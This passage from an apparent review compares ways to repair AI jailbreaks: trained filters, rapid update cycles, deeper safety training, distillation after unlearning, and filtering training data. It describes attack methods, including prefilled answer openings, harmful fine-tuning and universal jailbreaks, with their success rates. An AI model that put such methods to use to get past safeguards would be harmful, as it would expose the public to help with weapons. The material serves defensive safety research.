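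If a jailbreak originally works 50% of the time, a 99.6% cut lowers its success rate to 0.2%, so an attacker would need about 500 tries on average, assuming the tries are independent. A 93.6% cut lowers the rate to 3.2%, or about 31 tries. The filter works far better against people who copy a published jailbreak than against people who modify it.

Without the imitations, attacks of both sorts succeeded about 12% of the time on average after the filter's training, compared with 1.3% with all 1,000. A simpler filter, which searched prompts for patterns of characters, also did well on the kinds of attack it had seen but much worse on the variants.

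Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, but those prompts came from a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations that also supplied training prompts for the filter. This is an easier test than PatchBench's, whose harmless requests closely resemble the harmful ones. The researchers also chose the unseen variants in advance, so the test included no attacks adapted to the new filter. They acknowledge that attackers who understand the method might find ways around it.

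### How fast does a repair have to be?

A developer can repair a jailbreak after the first successful attack and still prevent serious harm, if causing that harm takes an attacker much longer than one conversation. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use this idea in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. Their hypothetical developer collects new jailbreaks from its own monitoring, the internet and a reward program. It adds them to the training data and updates both the model and its classifiers every 24 hours.

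The argument measures safeguards by the time they cost an attacker. Let p₀(t) be the chance that someone causes serious harm after t days of work with an unprotected model, and p₁(t) the chance with a protected one. If the person makes Q requests a day and spends E(r) days getting past the safeguards to obtain r answers, then:

p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p₀(r/Q)

In other words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but E(r) days later. The expected harm per year is then:

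R = a · D · ∫ p₁(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. Safeguards reduce the risk when they add more days than most people will spend.

A filter gives much less protection when the company updates it slowly. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers, makes three requests a day, and takes two days to find a working jailbreak. If the company closes each jailbreak after one day of use, the attacker has to find 20 of them, which takes 60 days: 40 of searching and 20 of use. If the company takes 20 days to close each one, the attacker needs only one jailbreak and finishes in 22 days.

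Under the safety case, a company also has up to a month to correct a deployment if the estimated risk is approaching the limit, by improving the safeguards or restricting access. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated every safeguard, and the risk took three months to cross the limit. The one-month period is arbitrary and the simulation's settings are only examples, so these figures illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of how long a real company has.

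Updating every 24 hours requires the developer to learn about jailbreaks almost immediately. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 for 30 days partly for this reason, and it opened a program that lets anyone report a cybersecurity jailbreak. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the program's openness but notes that it pays nothing and doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons. The article adds that most other AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private and uses it sparingly could also escape notice.

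The developer must then train, test and release the repair within a day. Anthropic announced its new classifier 18 days after the export order, although that period included reviewing the evidence with the government. The more precise biology classifier took several weeks. A daily schedule leaves little time to check whether the repair refuses harmless requests, so a company may have to block too much at first and correct it later, as Anthropic did. Updating the main model every day, as assumed in the safety case, would be even harder, because each update could change behavior unrelated to the jailbreak.

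The argument also assumes that a novice needs at least two weeks of work to have any chance of causing large-scale harm. That may be reasonable for some weapons, but it fits cybersecurity less well, because one answer that reveals an unknown flaw in important software could be enough for a skilled attacker. Clymer and colleagues say that a developer probably couldn't update its safeguards quickly enough to prevent harm that fast, and they leave the problem open.

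## Would retraining the model close the hole better?

Retraining can close a hole more durably than a patch, but mainly when the hole depends on dangerous knowledge and the developer keeps that knowledge out of the new weights. "Retraining" can mean another round of safety training, which takes fairly little compute but leaves the knowledge in place. It can also mean training a new network, either to imitate the old model (distillation) or on different data.

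### Another round of safety training

Safety training can have a shallow effect. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with the base models they came from and found that, on harmful requests, their predictions differed most in the first few tokens of the answer.

Those tokens matter a lot. When the researchers started a Llama-2 base model's answers with a refusal, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%, although the model had received no safety training. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal. The reason is visible in how probabilities combine:

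p(harmful answer) = p(harmful opening) × p(the rest, given that opening)

Suppose safety training lowers the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The model then gives a harmful answer less than 0.1% of the time. But an attacker who supplies the opening makes the first factor 1, so the model gives a harmful answer 90% of the time.

Ordinary safety training does little to lower the second factor. People don't write example answers that start to help with a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own answers, which rarely begin harmfully once it has learned to refuse.

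To close the hole, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 256 examples in which the answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. They also mixed in ordinary instructions paired with the model's original answers, to preserve its other behavior.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies the first 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Attacker supplies the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
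| GCG | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changes to how the model picks tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The quality of ordinary answers fell only slightly. This training used so few examples that it could itself count as a patch, but the retrained model was still vulnerable to deliberate training on harmful examples. Six steps of such training on 100 examples had raised the original model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

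In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues limited how far fine-tuning could change the probabilities of the first five tokens. After harmful fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without the limit. A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers could impose this limit, but someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore it.

Later work has tried to extend the effect of safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a training schedule that, over the whole answer, suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method. The gain was nearly as large between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded.

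*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a way to use a harmfulness signal already present in the model. Partway through an answer, software inserts the marker tokens that normally come just before an answer starts. Activations at these markers separate harmful answers from harmless ones much more clearly than activations at the answer's own tokens do, and the separation grows as the answer continues. This is consistent with Chua and colleagues' finding that the harmfulness signal often returns after a jailbroken model has begun to comply.

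### New models still have holes

Shallow safety training is still a problem in 2026. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) tested a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot had released the month before. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers started its answer with the same short text every time, it complied with up to 99.4%.

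Newer models resist some jailbreaks better. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, a LessWrong post, reports one run of a single jailbreak on 179 harmful prompts. The jailbreak succeeded 99.4% of the time against Kimi K2.5 and 20% against the newer Kimi K3, and high reasoning effort reduced these rates to 23.5% and 0%. But more reasoning made the Gemini 2.5 models less safe. It helped Gemini 3 and 3.1, but they remained far from immune.

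Leading closed models have holes too. The clearest official evidence from 2026 is the UK AI Security Institute's discovery of a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. A year earlier, FAR.AI reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that GPT-5 had stronger safeguards against weapons misuse than OpenAI's earlier o3. FAR.AI's testers still bypassed all the real-time safeguards, and OpenAI fixed the problem before release.

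These comparisons can't show how much of the improvement came from safety training, because closed models also have filters and each new version differs in many other ways. For open-weight models, even a perfect successor doesn't close the hole in the old version, which people can still run. FAR.AI makes this point in *Security Stress Test*, which describes a single reusable text that gets past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

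### Distilling the model into a fresh one

Distillation trains a "student" network to match the token probabilities of a "teacher." In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that when the teacher has unlearned a subject, a student trained from scratch picks up the teacher's useful abilities but little of the suppressed knowledge.

The researchers first showed why training the old weights to copy good behavior isn't enough. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model until its outputs almost perfectly matched the English-only model's in both languages. When they later trained the bilingual model on Korean text, it relearned the language quickly.

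A randomly initialized network trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's weights had evidently kept something that no longer showed in its outputs. A patched model could similarly pass every behavioral test and still contain what the patch was supposed to remove.

In practice, developers don't have a model trained without the dangerous material, so Lee, Foote and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. They tried three unlearning methods, including RMU, on the languages and on arithmetic. In every case, the distilled student resisted relearning better than its teacher, and sometimes nearly as well as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted material. RMU worked less well on arithmetic, where it had already damaged the abilities it was supposed to preserve.

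Starting from a completely random network is expensive, so their method, UNDO, damages the unlearned model only partly and then repairs it by distillation:

θ(student) = (1 − α) · θ(unlearned) + α · β · N

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to erase. For example, if a weight is 0.5, its noise value is 0.2, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, then the student's weight starts at 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. A larger α makes relearning harder but requires more distillation to restore the useful abilities.

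At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing power. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. UNDO still takes far more computing power than unlearning alone, but companies already distill large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and unlearning a subject before doing so would add little computation.

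The evidence is weaker for dangerous knowledge than for Korean or arithmetic. On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO made WMDP knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the general knowledge score by 4.9 points on average. Some other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers think they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. They also tested only relearning, not jailbreak prompts.

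### Leaving dangerous text out from the start

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model without hazardous biology text makes it harder to misuse. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms drawn from research papers related to the WMDP biology questions. Documents with two or more of these terms went to a small classifier, which decided whether to remove them. More than 90% of documents had fewer than two terms and never reached the classifier, so the filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms, about 8% of the main training set.

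The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities. To test their resistance, the researchers fine-tuned them on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly weakened circuit breakers but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

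O'Brien, Casper and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't many in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker who can do that can probably continue for longer. They expect suitable training text to be harder to get than computing time. Creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and text about real weapons would probably be harder to obtain.

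A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, so each question came with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the passage, but models with circuit breakers did not. Combining the two defenses therefore gave broader protection, though none of the models resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned them and supplied the passage. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that online search tools can supply missing information in the same way.

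This weakness matters less if the attacker has to find the dangerous text first, because the attacker could then read it directly. It could even be useful to a company that controls access. The company could give approved biologists a model connected to a restricted database and give everyone else the same model without the database.

The *Deep Ignorance* models were small and had no chatbot training, and the main tests were multiple choice. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained even smaller models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, but they measured how the effect of filtering changes with model size. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual medical tokens, or prevented the model from learning to predict them, instead of removing whole documents.

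Filtering worked better as the models grew. An ordinary model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model. When the filter removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering also resisted fine-tuning ten times better than a leading unlearning method. The filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, despite having less medical knowledge.

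### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of removing data

In October 2026, Moonshot tried something similar with hacking skills before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during later training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

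The company then compared versions on its own test, which asks a model to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but it canceled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. An attacker could also use DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test.

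The removal probably did so little because exploit writing depends heavily on general ability. A model can't deduce the result of a particular virus experiment from ordinary biology, so removing the few papers that report the result keeps the model from learning it. But a model that learns to read unfamiliar code, find errors and test fixes has learned much of what writing an exploit requires, and removing that training would make it a worse programmer.

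O'Brien, Casper and colleagues draw a related distinction between precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, and tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply, which don't require it. They suspect that filtering training data works well only for precise knowledge. Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to jailbreak.

However, Moonshot's result is not a clean test of filtering. Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so the model may have kept security knowledge from K3's original training. A model trained without any hacking material from the start might score lower than 81%. The large gain over K3 still suggests that general training can build much of the skill.

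### Patches and retraining compared

To compare these options properly, researchers would need to patch one copy of a model with a known hole, retrain another copy, and attack both with the same budget. The studies discussed here did this for only some of the options, and mostly for dangerous knowledge. An asterisk marks a judgment based on separate studies because no study directly compared a patch with retraining.

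| Repair | Time | Computing cost | Precision | Resistance to prompts | Resistance to changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | Hours* | Very low* | Often blocks similar harmless requests* | Good against known jailbreaks, less certain against new ones* | None, since an attacker can leave it out* |
| Weight editing | Hours* | Very low* | Small general losses; nearby requests little tested* | Good against known jailbreaks* | Probably weak* |
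| Short training run, including unlearning | Hours to days* | Low | Small general losses, larger ones near the target | About as good as filtered data | Usually weak |
| Safety classifier | Days to weeks* | Low* | Leaves the model unchanged but blocks some harmless requests* | Strong in the best systems* | None, since it is a separate program* |
| New round of safety training | Weeks to months* | Moderate* | May change unrelated behavior* | Better, but new models still fail* | Weak* |
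| Unlearning, then distillation | Months for a large model* | 60–80% of full training at the strongest setting | Some general loss | Not tested* | Strong in small models |
| Training on filtered data | Months for a large model* | Full training plus under 1% | Little general loss | Good, unless the prompt supplies the knowledge | Strongest for precise knowledge |
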